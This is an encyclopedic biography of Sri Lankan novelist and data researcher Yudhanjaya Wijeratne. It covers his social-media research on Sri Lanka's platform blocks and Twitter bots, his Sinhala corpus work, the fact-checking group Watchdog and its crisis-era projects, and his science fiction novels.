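# Yudhanjaya Wijeratne: Sri Lankan novelist, data researcher and co-founder of Watchdog

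## How did Wijeratne become a data researcher, and what did he find at LIRNEasia?

Yudhanjaya Wijeratne (born November 1992) is a Sri Lankan science fiction novelist, data researcher and journalist. He began his career in a computer shop in Colombo, edited the technology news site Readme.lk from 2014 to 2016, and then worked for the software company WSO2. In 2017, the year his first novel came out, he joined LIRNEasia, a Colombo think tank that researches technology and infrastructure policy in the Asia-Pacific. He studied social media and the Sinhala language there. He co-founded Watchdog, a fact-checking and research collective, in 2019, and joined a government advisory committee on AI in 2025.

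Information about Wijeratne's early years comes mostly from his own account. He largely taught himself programming after leaving school and began work at the retailer Redline Technologies, where he learned to build computers and saw how a retail supply chain runs. He also tried to develop a game set in the far future, but the project failed, and he moved into technology journalism as the founding editor of Readme.lk. Neither his own career summary nor LIRNEasia's profile page *Yudhanjaya Wijeratne* mentions a degree or other formal qualification, but both are mainly lists of jobs, so he may still have one.

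Freedom House's *Sri Lanka*, an assessment of internet freedom in the country, cites his February 2015 Readme article about free Wi-Fi on trains when it reports doubts about the speed and quality of public hotspots. He also blogged about politics and culture under the name Icaruswept. In 2015 he wrote there about the Colombo Port City, a large development that he says the government was still keeping secret, and he counts himself among the first journalists allowed in. The same year he mapped who held influence on Twitter and Facebook during the general election. The analysis resembled his later research, in which he collected public posts in bulk and used them to work out who was reaching whom.

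Wijeratne says he worked in 2016 and 2017 at WSO2, a company that makes middleware, the software that lets other programs exchange data. While there, he wrote papers on clients such as Transport for London, began his novel *Numbercaste*, and worked on the WSO2 Election Monitor, which tracked attention and sentiment around the 2016 US election. According to the think tank LIRNEasia, the monitor analysed close to a million tweets a day. Wijeratne says he designed it and led the work, while LIRNEasia says he helped design and build it.

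LIRNEasia says it employed Wijeratne from April 2017 to October 2021 and lists his post as senior researcher on its Data, Algorithms and Policy team. Wijeratne gives the dates as 2017 to 2020. LIRNEasia's dates are more exact and probably more reliable.

At LIRNEasia, Wijeratne and his colleague Keshan de Silva used Sri Lankan phone records, largely from 2013 and with subscribers' identities masked, to estimate how much the population around Jaffna grew during the annual Nallur festival. His team also used Facebook data to study connections between countries, and he criticised a draft cyber-defence bill under which a new agency could designate even company computers as critical infrastructure. A riot prompted the work that drew the most outside attention.

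### The blocks of 2018 and 2019

In February and March 2018 rumours on social media helped to set off attacks on Muslims, first in Ampara in the east and then around Digana, in Kandy district. The government declared a state of emergency and, by Freedom House's account, blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, Viber and Instagram across the country from 7 to 15 March. (CPJ's *Social media still blocked in Sri Lanka following terror attack* (2019), from the Committee to Protect Journalists, gives the length of the ban as 72 hours.)

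To find out whether the block had worked, Wijeratne gathered 63,800 Facebook posts and 30,000 tweets and compared activity during the block with the weeks before it. He told the reporter Snip that Facebook activity had fallen, but only to its level in January and February, before the violence (*In the aftermath of Easter Sunday’s attacks, researchers criticize Sri Lanka’s block*). People were getting round the block with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through a server elsewhere. BuzzFeed News' *We Had To Stop Facebook* also reports that Google searches for "VPN" spiked at the time and that extremists kept posting. CPJ, citing his analysis on the publishing site Medium, reports that the block had also cut off some unrelated websites, including his own.

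This is good evidence that people got around the block, but weaker evidence that the block had no effect. Activity had evidently risen above its usual level when the violence broke out, so a return to normal was still a drop, and nobody knows how much people would have posted during a week of riots if Facebook had stayed open. A count of posts also leaves out people who only read and private messages on WhatsApp.

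The block had another purpose, to get Facebook's attention, which his numbers could not test. Harin Fernando, then the telecommunications minister, told BuzzFeed News that Facebook would take three or four months to respond to complaints, and that the company would worry about other countries copying the ban. Facebook quickly sent what officials and civil society groups called its highest-level delegation to Sri Lanka so far, and the government lifted the block hours after the meetings. The block was a poor way to stop people posting, but it seems to have worked better as a way to get Facebook to respond.

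The government blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and other services again a year later, after suicide bombers killed more than 250 people in churches and hotels on Easter Sunday, 21 April 2019. Four days after the bombings, Wijeratne published a piece in Slate headlined *The Social Media Block Isn't Helping Sri Lanka*. The same week he told Snip that false stories were still spreading, including hoax warnings of another attack and a claim that police would arrest anyone caught using a VPN. A government that really wanted to shut out social media, he said, would need something like China's firewall, which would cost millions of dollars. He also regarded social media as "a democratic force" in a country with a long history of cracking down on the press.

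In an email that the Daily Mirror reproduced from BuzzFeed News, Wijeratne conceded that social media was not entirely a force for good and called Facebook "utterly terrible" at countering hate speech in Sri Lanka.

Himal Kotelawala, deputy editor of the Sri Lankan digital outlet Republic Next, disagreed with Wijeratne about the ban. He told CPJ that he thought it was necessary, having seen first-hand what circulated on Facebook and WhatsApp. In *Like Guns, Social Media Is a Weapon That Should Be Regulated*, the Wired columnist Cohen (2019) wrote that the shutdown felt like a turning point in relations with the platforms. HuffPost's *Sri Lanka's Social Media Ban Is Making Facebook Look Like A Victim* took a middle position, arguing that governments should leave the internet alone but that the idea of Facebook and WhatsApp as an antidote to state-controlled media was looking weak. This is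 a more serious challenge to Wijeratne because it questions the value of what the ban takes away, which can't be measured by counting posts.

Later events mostly supported Wijeratne's view of the blocks' effectiveness. Newsweek Pakistan's *Colombo failed to stem spread of disinformation despite a social media ban* describes a surge of false news during a nine-day blackout. In May 2019 the government imposed further blocks after attacks on mosques and Muslim-owned businesses. Hussain (2019), in *4/21 and the Way Forward for Sri Lanka’s Social Media Landscape*, cited media reports that these blocks did little to curb the riots, in which one person died, and a working paper on India suggesting that shutdowns can make violent mobilisation worse. Still, the fact that violence continued during a block does not show what would have happened without it.

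That month Wijeratne's employer, LIRNEasia, published *Many Sri Lankans Remained Unaffected by the Social Media Blocks* (2019), a release on its survey of the 2018 block, which complicated his explanation. People may have been unaffected because they had a VPN or because they hardly used social media, and only the VPN users support his explanation.

### The Twitter bots

The 2018 block left Twitter open, and it became the main platform for news of the violence. Late that March, prominent Sri Lankan users began to gain followers with no biography and no tweets, and some users gained 20 to 40 of them a day. Wijeratne was affected, as was Sanjana Hattotuwa, a researcher at the Centre for Policy Alternatives in Colombo and founder of the citizen journalism site Groundviews. They set out with the data analyst Raymond Serrato to learn what the accounts were and whom they were following.

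Twitter let users export a list of the accounts they had blocked. For *Weaponising 280 characters*, Hattotuwa, Wijeratne and Serrato (2018) combined the lists of Groundviews and 17 other users. These contained 40,239 blocks, covering 5,235 separate accounts. The researchers classed an account as a bot if it was unverified, had an empty biography and had tweeted fewer than five times, and 4,603 accounts met all three conditions.

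The paper calls these rules extremely conservative, since many bots have biographies and tweet. The rules do miss those bots, but they also catch any real person who signed up, followed some cricketers and never wrote anything. The block lists offer some protection against such mistakes, because a user had already found each account suspicious, though presumably for much the same reasons.

The accounts' creation dates fit poorly with the story of a sudden wave. Of the 4,603 accounts, only 105, about 2 percent, were created in 2018, and the rest dated from 2015. The researchers went on to analyse only the 2018 group. The "200,000 tweets" in the report's subtitle came from people those 105 bots followed, not from the "4,000 bots" it also mentions. The bots followed 2,229 people, and the researchers collected their profiles and most recent 100 tweets where the accounts were public.

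To find which accounts the bots followed in common, the team ranked the followed accounts by eigenvector centrality, which scores a point in a network more highly when well-connected points link to it. Mohamed Nasheed, the former president of the Maldives, ranked first. Below him were Sri Lankan politicians, cricketers, diplomats and journalists, and Bill Gates, whom the team suspected Twitter of suggesting to every new user. They found no sign that the bots were singling out critics of the government or of its predecessor.

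The authors did think the bots favoured people who share a lot of web links, because "https", "tco" and "amp" were the most common terms in both the biographies and the tweets. This inference looks weak. Twitter adds a t.co address to any tweet with a link or a picture, so the first two terms would be common in almost any sample. The authors read "amp" as a trace of Google's format for mobile web pages, but it is more likely left over from "&amp;amp;", the web code for an ampersand. They also did not compare these users with others whom the bots had not followed, which would have helped.

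Hattotuwa and colleagues concluded that there was "strategy and intent" behind the accounts and feared that someone would activate them around an election. They also listed more mundane possibilities, including a merchant registering accounts in bulk to sell later. Similar waves were hitting users in Myanmar, Vietnam, Cambodia and elsewhere in the same weeks, which seems to fit a regional seller at least as well as a Sri Lankan political faction. Time magazine quoted the report in its coverage of bots in the region, according to the ICT4Peace Foundation, which Hattotuwa advised.

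Twitter's limits on data hampered the work throughout. The researchers had to wait 15 minutes between batches of requests, and they estimated that repeating the analysis properly would take privileged access and more than 50 times as much data. Twitter did not answer their messages.

### The Sinhala corpus

Part of the problem with Facebook was language. Officials and advocates told BuzzFeed News that in March 2018 the company had two moderators who spoke Sinhala, both outside Sri Lanka. Facebook replied that it removed hate speech as soon as it became aware of it, and Hussain records that it later recruited Sinhala experts and expanded its machine translation. Wijeratne remained unconvinced. After the Easter bombings, he and some friends, the group that became Watchdog, were checking rumours by telephone. In an article reposted by the Sri Lanka Foundation, he wrote that Facebook had said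 several of the posts did not violate its community standards.

More broadly, he argues that platforms should admit how badly both their software and their human procedures handle languages like Sinhala, and should share data with local researchers who know those languages. Better language tools would not solve everything, because a program could read every word of a post correctly and still miss its meaning. BuzzFeed News describes a video, shared more than 17,000 times, in which a woman cuts open a bra and finds blobs of gel in the padding. The video drew on a rumour that Muslim shops were sterilising Sinhalese women, but left most of that rumour unsaid.

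Researchers call Sinhala a low-resource language because it has little of the digital text and software that language technology needs. This technology learns from a corpus, a large body of text collected for analysis or for training software. A language model, for example, is a program trained on text to predict, and so generate, more text, and it predicts badly when it has little text to learn from. Sinhala has about 17 million native speakers and is an official language only in Sri Lanka, so companies have had little commercial reason to develop these resources. Its written and spoken forms also have different grammars. Written verbs must agree with their subject in gender, number and person, while spoken Sinhala can use a single verb form for all nouns. *Survey on Publicly Available Sinhala Natural Language Processing Tools and Research* (De Silva, 2019) still called the language resource-poor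 in a September 2026 revision.

Wijeratne and the survey's author, Nisansa de Silva, tried to supply some of the missing text. An earlier corpus of 119 million words drew on newspapers, textbooks and other fairly formal writing. Wijeratne and de Silva (2020) wanted colloquial language, so for *Sinhala Language Corpora and Stopwords from a Decade of Sri Lankan Facebook* they collected posts through CrowdTangle, Facebook's own tool for following public pages. They used a shortened version of CrowdTangle's list of Sri Lankan politicians, media outlets, celebrities and sports channels. The posts run from January 2010 to February 2020.

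| Stage | Posts | Pages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded | 1,820,930 | – | – |
| Posts with usable text, all languages | 1,500,917 | 533 | 28.8 to 29.5 million |
| Posts tagged as Sinhala | 771,075 | – | – |
| Cleaned, Sinhala text only | 364,402 | 420 | 5,402,760 |

First they dropped posts without informative text. The remaining posts, in Sinhala, Tamil and English, became the larger of two corpora. Its word count depends on whether web addresses are counted as words. Next they ran fastText, a program that identifies languages, and kept the posts it tagged as Sinhala. Finally they stripped out punctuation, links and Latin, Tamil and Chinese characters, and removed two pages because their text was full of leftover formatting.

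At each step, the researchers ran into the poor software support for Sinhala that the corpus was meant to ease. FastText labelled a Sinhala slogan written in English letters as a mixture of English and Indonesian. The programming language R deleted a Sinhala vowel-cancelling mark, apparently because it treated the mark as punctuation, so the researchers had to use Perl for part of the cleaning. The "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" was misspelled in the data from Facebook, possibly because of a weakness in how Unicode handles one Sinhala sign.

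From the Sinhala corpus they then derived a list of stopwords, very common words such as "for" and "this" that analysts usually discard because they carry little information. They counted how often each of the 228,533 distinct words occurred, dropped those that occurred once, and converted each remaining count x into a standard score,

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean count and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts spread. A word with z = 2 is two standard deviations more frequent than average. The authors give their cut-off as "-1.5 < Z < 1.5 for a 93.3% threshold".

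That cannot be right as printed. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, 93.3 percent of values lie below z = 1.5, but only 86.6 percent lie between −1.5 and 1.5. Word counts do not follow a bell curve anyway, since a few words are extremely common and most are rare. The stated range would not select stopwords either. In any distribution, at least 55 percent of values lie within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean, so the range would include most of the vocabulary. The published list has 55 words and opens with the ten most frequent in the corpus. They must have come from above some cut-off at the top end, and the formula does not explain why the list stops where it does.

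Beside "for", "from" and "this", the list contains "Rajapaksa", "Mahinda", "minister", "parliamentary" and two words for "president". Mahinda Rajapaksa was president from 2005 to 2015, and his brother Gotabaya won the office in 2019. The list also includes "united" and "free", probably from the names of the United National Party and the Sri Lanka Freedom Party. Wijeratne and de Silva acknowledge that the corpus is heavily biased towards political conversation, which is unsurprising given how much of the text came from news outlets. But anyone who applied the list unedited to a study of Sri Lankan politics would remove words the study needed, including "president". They mention that researchers on Sanskrit, a related language, had good results from combining word frequency with manual vetting. They used frequency alone, though half an hour of vetting would have caught the worst cases.

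They released both corpora and the list on the code-sharing site GitHub under open terms. The official links to the 119-million-word corpus had already stopped working, and a copy survived because one of the two authors had kept an archive. De Silva argues in the survey that researchers who don't put their data and code online after publishing have held back work on Sinhala.

The paper is also relevant to Wijeratne's argument about data sharing, because the corpus depended on Facebook's permission to use CrowdTangle. The tool returned only around 200,000 posts per request, so the authors downloaded the decade of posts one year at a time. They could not find out how CrowdTangle chose which posts to return, so they had to assume that the sample was reasonably representative.

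## What is Watchdog, and what did it do under Wijeratne?

Watchdog began as a group of friends checking rumours after the Easter bombings and grew into a paid team of journalists, researchers and programmers. Wijeratne led it as chief executive and editor-in-chief, a job he says his co-founders talked him into. Its best-known work dates from 2022, when Sri Lanka's economy collapsed.

### The rumour-checking app

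Bhanuka Harischandra, a startup entrepreneur, founded Watchdog with Wijeratne, Nisal Periyapperuma, Ragulan Ketheeswaran and Safra Anver on 23 April 2019, two days after the bombings. Wijeratne writes that Harischandra only just escaped them. Within 36 hours the five had built an app. In *Watchdog Sri Lanka*, a notice on the software site Product Hunt, Periyapperuma describes the app as a collection of news, alerts and warnings that contributors sorted into facts and rumours.

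One false rumour claimed that Muslims had poisoned the water supply in Hunupitiya, in Colombo. Checking such a story meant reaching someone who knew what was happening there, and the group did much of its early checking by telephone. It then published the result, which users could share in the same chats where they had seen the rumour.

Other false stories used real pictures. SBS's *These are the false news stories that prompted a social media ban* reports that one photograph shared as a mass funeral after the bombings was an Agence France-Presse picture from 2006. A phone call is little help in checking a picture like that, because the checker has to find out where and when it was taken. SBS quotes Wijeratne as also arguing that the social media blocks put people who were trying to correct rumours at a disadvantage.

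Ketheeswaran recruited volunteers to translate the checks into Sinhala and Tamil, and within 90 days Watchdog had 25 to 30 of them. Sources disagree on the number of users. Christopher, in *Meet the fact-checkers decoding Sri Lanka’s meltdown*, a June 2022 profile for the technology news site Rest of World, reports almost 52,000 within the same 90 days. Wijeratne, in *Watchdog Sri Lanka*, a page on his own website, says over 200,000 within three months. Watchdog's *About Us* also gives the 200,000 figure but no period for it, so it may be a later total that Wijeratne has attached to the first three months. Since he also calls the Rest of World profile "thoroughly fact-checked", 52,000 is probably the better figure for mid-2019.

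The first Watchdog had little money. Wijeratne says he and Periyapperuma largely paid for it themselves and that it grew and shrank with the election cycle. Anver left in January 2020, and by April only Wijeratne and Periyapperuma remained. They paused the project that month, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The same month, the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore published a brief recommending Watchdog to the Sri Lankan government as a partner against false news (ISAS, 2020).

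### The 2022 relaunch

Watchdog came back in January 2022 with money from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an investigative journalism network. In a journal entry headed December 2021, Wijeratne says he raised $320,000 from OCCRP and left LIRNEasia to turn Watchdog into "a real company". This supports LIRNEasia's date for his departure over his own. On his website he puts the amount at $340,000, and he doesn't explain the difference in either place. The money paid for full-time staff working in English, Sinhala and Tamil.

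The founders also set up Appendix, a holding company for Watchdog and other things they wanted to work on. Watchdog tries out Appendix's new technology.

The new Watchdog described itself as an open-source intelligence collective. Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is investigation using publicly available material such as videos, satellite images and government records. Wijeratne called the group "a junkyard version of Bellingcat", after the investigative organisation that made these methods famous. Watchdog says it automatically collects data from websites, analyses public documents and datasets, and combines these with reporting on the ground.

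Wijeratne told Christopher that Watchdog's aim was to help people "understand the infrastructure they use", by which he meant laws, policies and social contracts as well as physical structures. This explains why it covered subjects that seem unusual for a fact-checker. It published long articles on electricity, transport and the national debt, and one project on farming policy went back to the 11th century.

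Christopher counted 12 people on the team in mid-2022. Wijeratne has since complained that the profile says too much about him and too little about his colleagues. Periyapperuma ran the technology, and the engineer Ishan Marikar worked on most of the public tools. Umesh Moramudali, who lectures at the University of Colombo, was the economist. Mohamed Fairooz, editor of the Tamil weekly *Vidivelli*, and the journalist Aisha Nazim were associate editors. Nishadi Gunatilake and Kesavan Selvarajah translated into Sinhala and Tamil. Minoli Wijetunga managed projects and later became chief operating officer. Wijetunga and the researcher Amalini De Sayrah had edited Hattotuwa's site, Groundviews.

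### The protest tracker

By the spring of 2022 Sri Lanka could not pay for imports of food, medicine and fuel. Crowds were using the slogan "Gota go home" to demand that President Gotabaya Rajapaksa resign. Watchdog started logging the protests on 1 April, at first only to record locations for its own fact-checking. As the protests spread, it asked readers taking part to send in what they saw.

Watchdog (2022) describes the method in the notes to its published data. The team gathered videos and posts in a shared spreadsheet and went through them one at a time. For each protest they recorded the date and worked out the location (geolocation), which investigators usually do by matching buildings, signs and roads in the footage to maps and other pictures. They tagged the crowd as small, medium or large and noted who had organised it, such as local people, students or a trade union. Watchdog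 warned users of the online map that entries appeared a day or two after the event.

One record describes a small protest in Matara, on the south coast, on 17 April, and links to a tweet by the Daily Mirror newspaper. An asterisk shows that the team could locate the protest only to within about a kilometre. Readers can check an entry by following its link, which makes the tracker more useful than a total alone.

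In June 2022, Christopher said the dataset had 597 protests and 49 conflicts, and called it the most comprehensive online archive of these events. The version Watchdog released that December had 623 protests and 51 conflicts. The conflicts were attacks on members of parliament in revenge for an attack on the main protest camp in Colombo on 9 May. Watchdog recorded one of them at the ancestral home of Mahinda Rajapaksa, the president's brother and prime minister at the time.

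Watchdog says it stopped tracking protests on 9 May because by then at least as many were about shortages of essentials as about the president. But the data run to 19 May, so the team evidently kept adding some events.

News organisations used the figures early. On 6 April, the Reuters report *In stunning reversal, protests leave Sri Lanka's ruling dynasty teetering* (Ghoshal and Jayasinghe, 2022) cited Watchdog's figure of more than 100 demonstrations since the previous week, from southern beach towns to the Tamil-speaking north. Reuters also used the data to map the protests, and Wijeratne says Watchdog shared data with the BBC World Service and the American broadcaster NPR.

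The government argued that most people still supported it. In the Reuters report, its chief whip, Johnston Fernando, pointed to the 6.9 million people who had voted for the president in 2019. Later in April, Mahinda Rajapaksa said the masses were with him and the protesters had always been against him. The Daily Mirror used Watchdog's data to answer him.

The data are good evidence against part of what he said. The Rajapaksas come from the south, and protests in a southern town like Matara are hard to attribute to their old opponents alone. But the tracker counted gatherings, and Watchdog's notes don't define small and large crowds by number of people. The tracker could show that protest was widespread, but not how many of Rajapaksa's voters had deserted him. It also relied on people to film protests and post or send the footage, so it probably missed some events in places where Watchdog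 had few readers.

### The burials at Oddamavadi

In April 2020 the government made cremation compulsory for everyone who died of COVID-19. Officials said burials could contaminate groundwater, although the World Health Organization's guidance allowed both burial and cremation. The rule affected Muslims most, because their religion requires burial. In early 2021, after months of protest at home and abroad, the government permitted burials again, but only at one site at Oddamavadi, in the east, about 290 km from Colombo.

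Watchdog's *Oddamavadi no rest for the dead* reports that workers buried 3,634 people at Oddamavadi between March 2021 and March 2022. At the peak, in August 2021, they buried 40 to 60 a day. Watchdog calls the site "essentially a mass grave" because the markers carry numbers instead of names.

The team visited the site, interviewed villagers and officials, and obtained the burial logs, which volunteer workers had often kept. They encrypted the names, shortened the addresses and mapped where the dead had come from, which was all over the country. The logs listed Buddhists, Hindus and foreigners as well as Muslims, aged from seven days to 103 years. The article also uses satellite images, but its main findings seem to come from the logs, the interviews and an official request for information.

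That request, made under rules that let Sri Lankans ask public bodies for records, sought details of spending by Itukama, the president's COVID-19 relief fund. The fund had raised about 2.02 billion rupees and paid out 197 million, less than a tenth. Of the money paid out, 67.5 million went on "advocacy" and nothing went to Oddamavadi, where the local council and Muslim donors covered much of the cost. Watchdog describes the remaining 1.83 billion rupees as "unused and unaccounted for", but the figures show only that the money was unspent, not that any was missing.

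Villagers also lost land. Jawfer, a farmer, gave three acres willingly, but Watchdog reports that the authorities took land from 13 others without their consent. One of them, M.A. Muhideen, said officials had promised him replacement land within ten days and that he was still waiting more than a year later.

The article gives conflicting accounts of who paid for transport. A former member of parliament said families paid, and that the cost from Jaffna was 85,000 rupees. The health ministry's COVID-19 coordinator, Anver Hamdani, said the army paid to move the bodies and relatives paid only for their own travel. Hamdani's version is more likely, because the secretary of Colombo's mosque federation, who was otherwise critical of the government's help, also credited the army with the transport.

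The article is less careful with another of Hamdani's statements. It cites him to explain why the government gave up compulsory cremation in 2021, but he was describing a March 2022 decision on burials in cemeteries closer to home.

Wijeratne says the investigation involved "hundreds" of information requests, but the article describes only one. Agencies may have refused or ignored the rest, or he may be counting requests for other stories too. In September 2022 Mudugamuwa covered the villagers' case in the newspaper The Morning. Her report brought the land claims to more readers but relied on Watchdog for them, so it did not confirm them independently.

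### Elixir

Sri Lanka imports most of its medicines, and in early 2022 hospitals were running out. The government's information department denied there was a crisis. Watchdog responded with fact-checks, then built Elixir, a public database of what hospitals needed, so that donors would know what to send.

Watchdog's *The Sri Lankan medical crisis, explained* introduced the Elixir software in April 2022. Elixir combined lists from the health ministry with requests from hospital staff. The ministry's urgent list had 38 medicines, including 17.5 million tablets of the epilepsy drug sodium valproate. A longer list had another 278 medicines and 112 types of equipment.

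Watchdog's *How to donate to medicalcrisislk* explained to donors that hospital requests were smaller and quicker to meet, but that the person making one might not know everything the hospital needed. Watchdog relied on organisations it had vetted to verify each request.

The Sri Lanka Red Cross Society later took over Elixir, and accounts of its origin differ. The Sunday Observer's *Red Cross Society launches ‘Elixir’* (2022) says the Red Cross designed and operated the platform. *Sri Lanka Red Cross Society’s ‘Elixir’, a source of strength* (Rathnayake, 2023), written by a member of the society's staff, dates the launch to October 2022. Neither article mentions Watchdog. Wijeratne says his team built Elixir and it then moved to the Red Cross's web address.

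Watchdog's April article shows that it had a working database called Elixir six months before the Red Cross launch, so his claim to the original is sound. The Red Cross version also matched donations to requests and combined several hospitals' needs to get bulk discounts. The Red Cross and its volunteers may well have designed much of that, and the Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest software, dates the project to a partnership with the Red Cross that began in July 2022.

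Wijeratne says that Elixir channelled millions of rupees in medical aid. Rathnayake describes one donation of 24 bottles of the anaesthetic sevoflurane, worth about two million rupees (just over $6,000), to the national hospital in Kandy in December 2022. A ward master there said the bottles helped keep the operating rooms working for more than three months. This donation makes Wijeratne's claim believable, but the amount was small compared with a national shortage of millions of tablets.

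### Funders and accusations

A foreign organisation was paying Watchdog's staff while they published material that embarrassed the government, and some people concluded that the group was a political tool. Wijeratne says accusers have called it a plant of the government, the opposition, the CIA, NATO and the Tamil Tigers, the separatist force that lost Sri Lanka's civil war. Others have accused it of working for regime change. He mostly blames corrupt politicians and anonymous accounts. He also says state intelligence officers came to the door and people threatened to burn down the office. He is the only source for these reports, and he gives no dates or names.

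Watchdog's published list of funders names OCCRP as the main one, for regular research and fact-checks in three languages. It also includes IREX, an American education and development nonprofit, for a course on media literacy and misinformation. The list omits the amounts and the sources of OCCRP's and IREX's own money, so readers cannot tell from it whether any came from a foreign government.

Wijeratne replied with a joke, asking the accusers to get their stories straight and inviting the CIA, or anyone else, to pay for the office's milk powder. The accusations do contradict one another, but one of them could still be right. A better defence is that readers can check much of the work themselves, whoever paid for it, as with the links in the protest tracker. They cannot check whether the funding influenced Watchdog's choice of subjects, although the collapse of the economy, its main subject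 in 2022, was an obvious choice even without a foreign sponsor.

Watchdog's tone probably didn't make it popular with the government either. In June 2022 it published a review of the State Pharmaceuticals Corporation's plans for new software under the headline "The Monstrous Idiocy of the SPC".

### From articles to tools

Late in 2022 Watchdog began to focus more on tools and datasets that other people could use. In December it released the protest data under an open licence. It also launched Databank, a shared collection of government statistics, and Lanka Kitchen, software to help run community kitchens. Watchdog said Databank was needed because public institutions published plenty of data but organised it badly. Other projects included a long-term record of food prices and two AI tools, AskWatchdog and Dissect.

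Some of Watchdog's work took the form of games. For *Colombo: Skylines*, the team rebuilt Colombo at full scale in the city-building game *Cities: Skylines* to illustrate proposals for transport policy. *Salt Water Pilgrims*, with art by Joshua Perera and programming by Sachintha Adikari, puts the player in the place of Sri Lankans who leave the country to find work.

Wijeratne hoped that these projects would stay useful after the team had finished. In December 2022 he wrote that if he could not raise more money, "we open source everything and go farm vegetables".

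It is unclear whether Watchdog still publishes. Its home page was online in July 2026 but showed only topic headings and no dated new work. One of the last dated signs of activity is LIRNEasia's *Introducing Dissect* (November 2023), which names Wijeratne and Marikar as part of the team behind the tool. Watchdog's undated staff page still lists Wijeratne as editor-in-chief. On his own website, an older description of Watchdog calls the tool-building phase "now", while the current one puts it in the past tense and gives him no present role. This suggests the work has wound down, though neither version mentions a closure.

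## How did he move from self-publishing to publishing houses?

Wijeratne wrote his first novel, *The Waste*, at fifteen. It ran to 132,000 words, and he never published it. He started his next novel, *Numbercaste*, in 2015, while he was editing Readme.lk. In *Introspecting on Numbercaste* (2017), a note from the day he uploaded the finished book to Amazon, he describes two false starts. A draft about a journalist interviewing a reclusive chief executive stalled after twenty pages, and a second draft had four main characters, which was more than he could handle. Then he took a job at WSO2, saw how much work went into making a technology company look impressive, and rebuilt the story around an employee who watches such a company grow.

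By November 2016 he had a draft of over 75,000 words. The Sri Lankan novelist Nayomi Munaweera and CD Athuraliya, a colleague who worked on machine learning, urged him to hold it back and revise. He did, so a short story came out first.

In April 2017, Wijeratne self-published "The Slow Sad Suicide of Rohan Wijeratne" on Amazon. It follows a suicidal alcoholic who signs up to be frozen and shot into a black hole. He also gave it away to anyone who sent him an email address, and collected just over a thousand addresses. When his novel *Numbercaste* came out that July, these readers were the first to buy it and review it on Amazon, he explained in the Sunday Times' *Showing the world we too can write science fiction*. Other self-published science fiction authors were building email lists the same way and shared readers with him.

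He had little choice but to self-publish. On his page about *Numbercaste*, he says he knew of no publisher in Sri Lanka that would take science fiction and knew nothing about agents.

### *Numbercaste* and the HarperCollins deal

In *Numbercaste*, Patrick Udo joins NumberCorp, a Silicon Valley company of the 2030s that uses social media data to give each person a score called the Number. Wijeratne calls it "PageRank for people", after Google's method of ranking web pages by the links to them. Influence brings rewards, and people without it lose out.

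The idea came partly from credit scores, which he had written about at WSO2, and in the novel he considers whether the Number would be worse than what we have. Under the Number, an artist can matter as much as a billionaire and politicians find it hard to be corrupt, but everyone lives in an "algorithmically enforced caste system". In *Love the journey. Live for it* (Shenoy, 2018), an interview with the technology site FactorDaily, he said that loyalty schemes already work a little like this. A rich man who spends a lot at the supermarket gets a discount, while the poor man behind him in the queue pays full price.

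China's experiments with social credit were another source. In 2017 Wijeratne took reports of a coming national system as proof that he had got the concept right. He now refers to "increasingly unhinged Western reporting" on the subject, so he seems more doubtful of some of those reports.

He says the short story reached number one on Amazon in science fiction and literary fiction. Lanka Comic Con's *The Sri Lankan Sci-fi Novel "Numbercaste" just dropped, and it's hot* puts it at number one in short stories. *Numbercaste* briefly led the hard science fiction list. These rankings show that people were buying the books, but a book can briefly lead a narrow category without many sales, and he gives no sales figures.

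The reviews were good. Samarajiva, one of Wijeratne's mentors at LIRNEasia, saw in the book the possible beginnings of "a truly South Asian science fiction" in *Efflorescence of South Asian sci-fi*. Shenoy had found the novel by chance online, which is better evidence that it was reaching readers outside Wijeratne's circle.

Wijeratne credits *Numbercaste* with getting him his first agent, Kanishka Gupta, and, through Gupta, a deal with HarperCollins India. He doesn't say what persuaded the agent or the publisher. The order of events suggests that the mailing list and early reviews helped by giving a publisher some sign of demand for a kind of book that had almost no local market.

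In May 2018 Shenoy reported that the HarperCollins deal covered four books, *Numbercaste* and the Commonwealth Empire trilogy. *A book dreamt up partly in Pilawoos*, a 2023 profile by Senerath-Yapa, puts the number at five, as does LIRNEasia's biography. Four is probably right for the original deal, since Shenoy was writing at the time and his figure matches the titles, but HarperCollins may have added a fifth later. Senerath-Yapa also calls it the biggest deal ever for a Sri Lankan author, but gives no sum.

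The production company Endemol Shine later took an option on *Numbercaste*, which gave it the exclusive right to develop a film for a limited time without buying the film rights outright. Wijeratne calls the deal a "footnote" in the vast world of Indian media.

### *The Inhuman Race* and the Chinese room

The first book of the trilogy, *The Inhuman Race*, came out in late 2018. In the book, the First World War never happened, and in 2033 Britain still has its empire and mines thorium in India and Sri Lanka to power its war machines. Wijeratne began with a story about AI among the ruins of Colombo, which he compares to *Lord of the Flies*, and worked out the history afterwards. He says he split the timeline in 1914, but the Song dynasty, which in reality fell in 1279, still rules his China, so the change must have come much earlier. He drew on British colonial records and his reporting on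 the Colombo Port City. In a 2018 note on the book, he says he was also interested in the "complicity that the colonized often fall into".

The novel explores whether machines can be conscious and whether they should have rights. It addresses a famous 1980 argument by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to work out which symbols to copy and pass back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he understands the language, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

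If Searle is right, a machine could plead for its life without meaning anything by it, and its owner could ignore the plea. A review that Wijeratne quotes on his page about the novel says that in one sequence he "subverts" the argument and turns it against its original premise. Philosophers often reply to Searle that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if the man, who is only one part of it, doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. The colonial setting is relevant to this dispute because empires also found reasons to discount what their subjects said and felt.

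The rest of the trilogy has taken longer than planned. Wijeratne told Rodrigo (2023), in *Many people are going to be incredibly unhappy about this book*, that he rewrote the second book, *The Inhuman Peace*, four times and fell a year and a half behind his deadline. That book has since come out. He told Platform magazine to expect the third, *The Inhuman War*, in 2020, but his website still lists it as "Coming soon".

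He also wrote "Messenger" with the American fantasy author R.R. Virdi. It was a finalist for the 2018 Nebula Award for Best Novelette, one of the main prizes in science fiction. Senerath-Yapa calls him the only Sri Lankan ever nominated for a Nebula, which is true if one doesn't count Arthur C. Clarke, the British writer who won the award and spent more than half his life in Sri Lanka.

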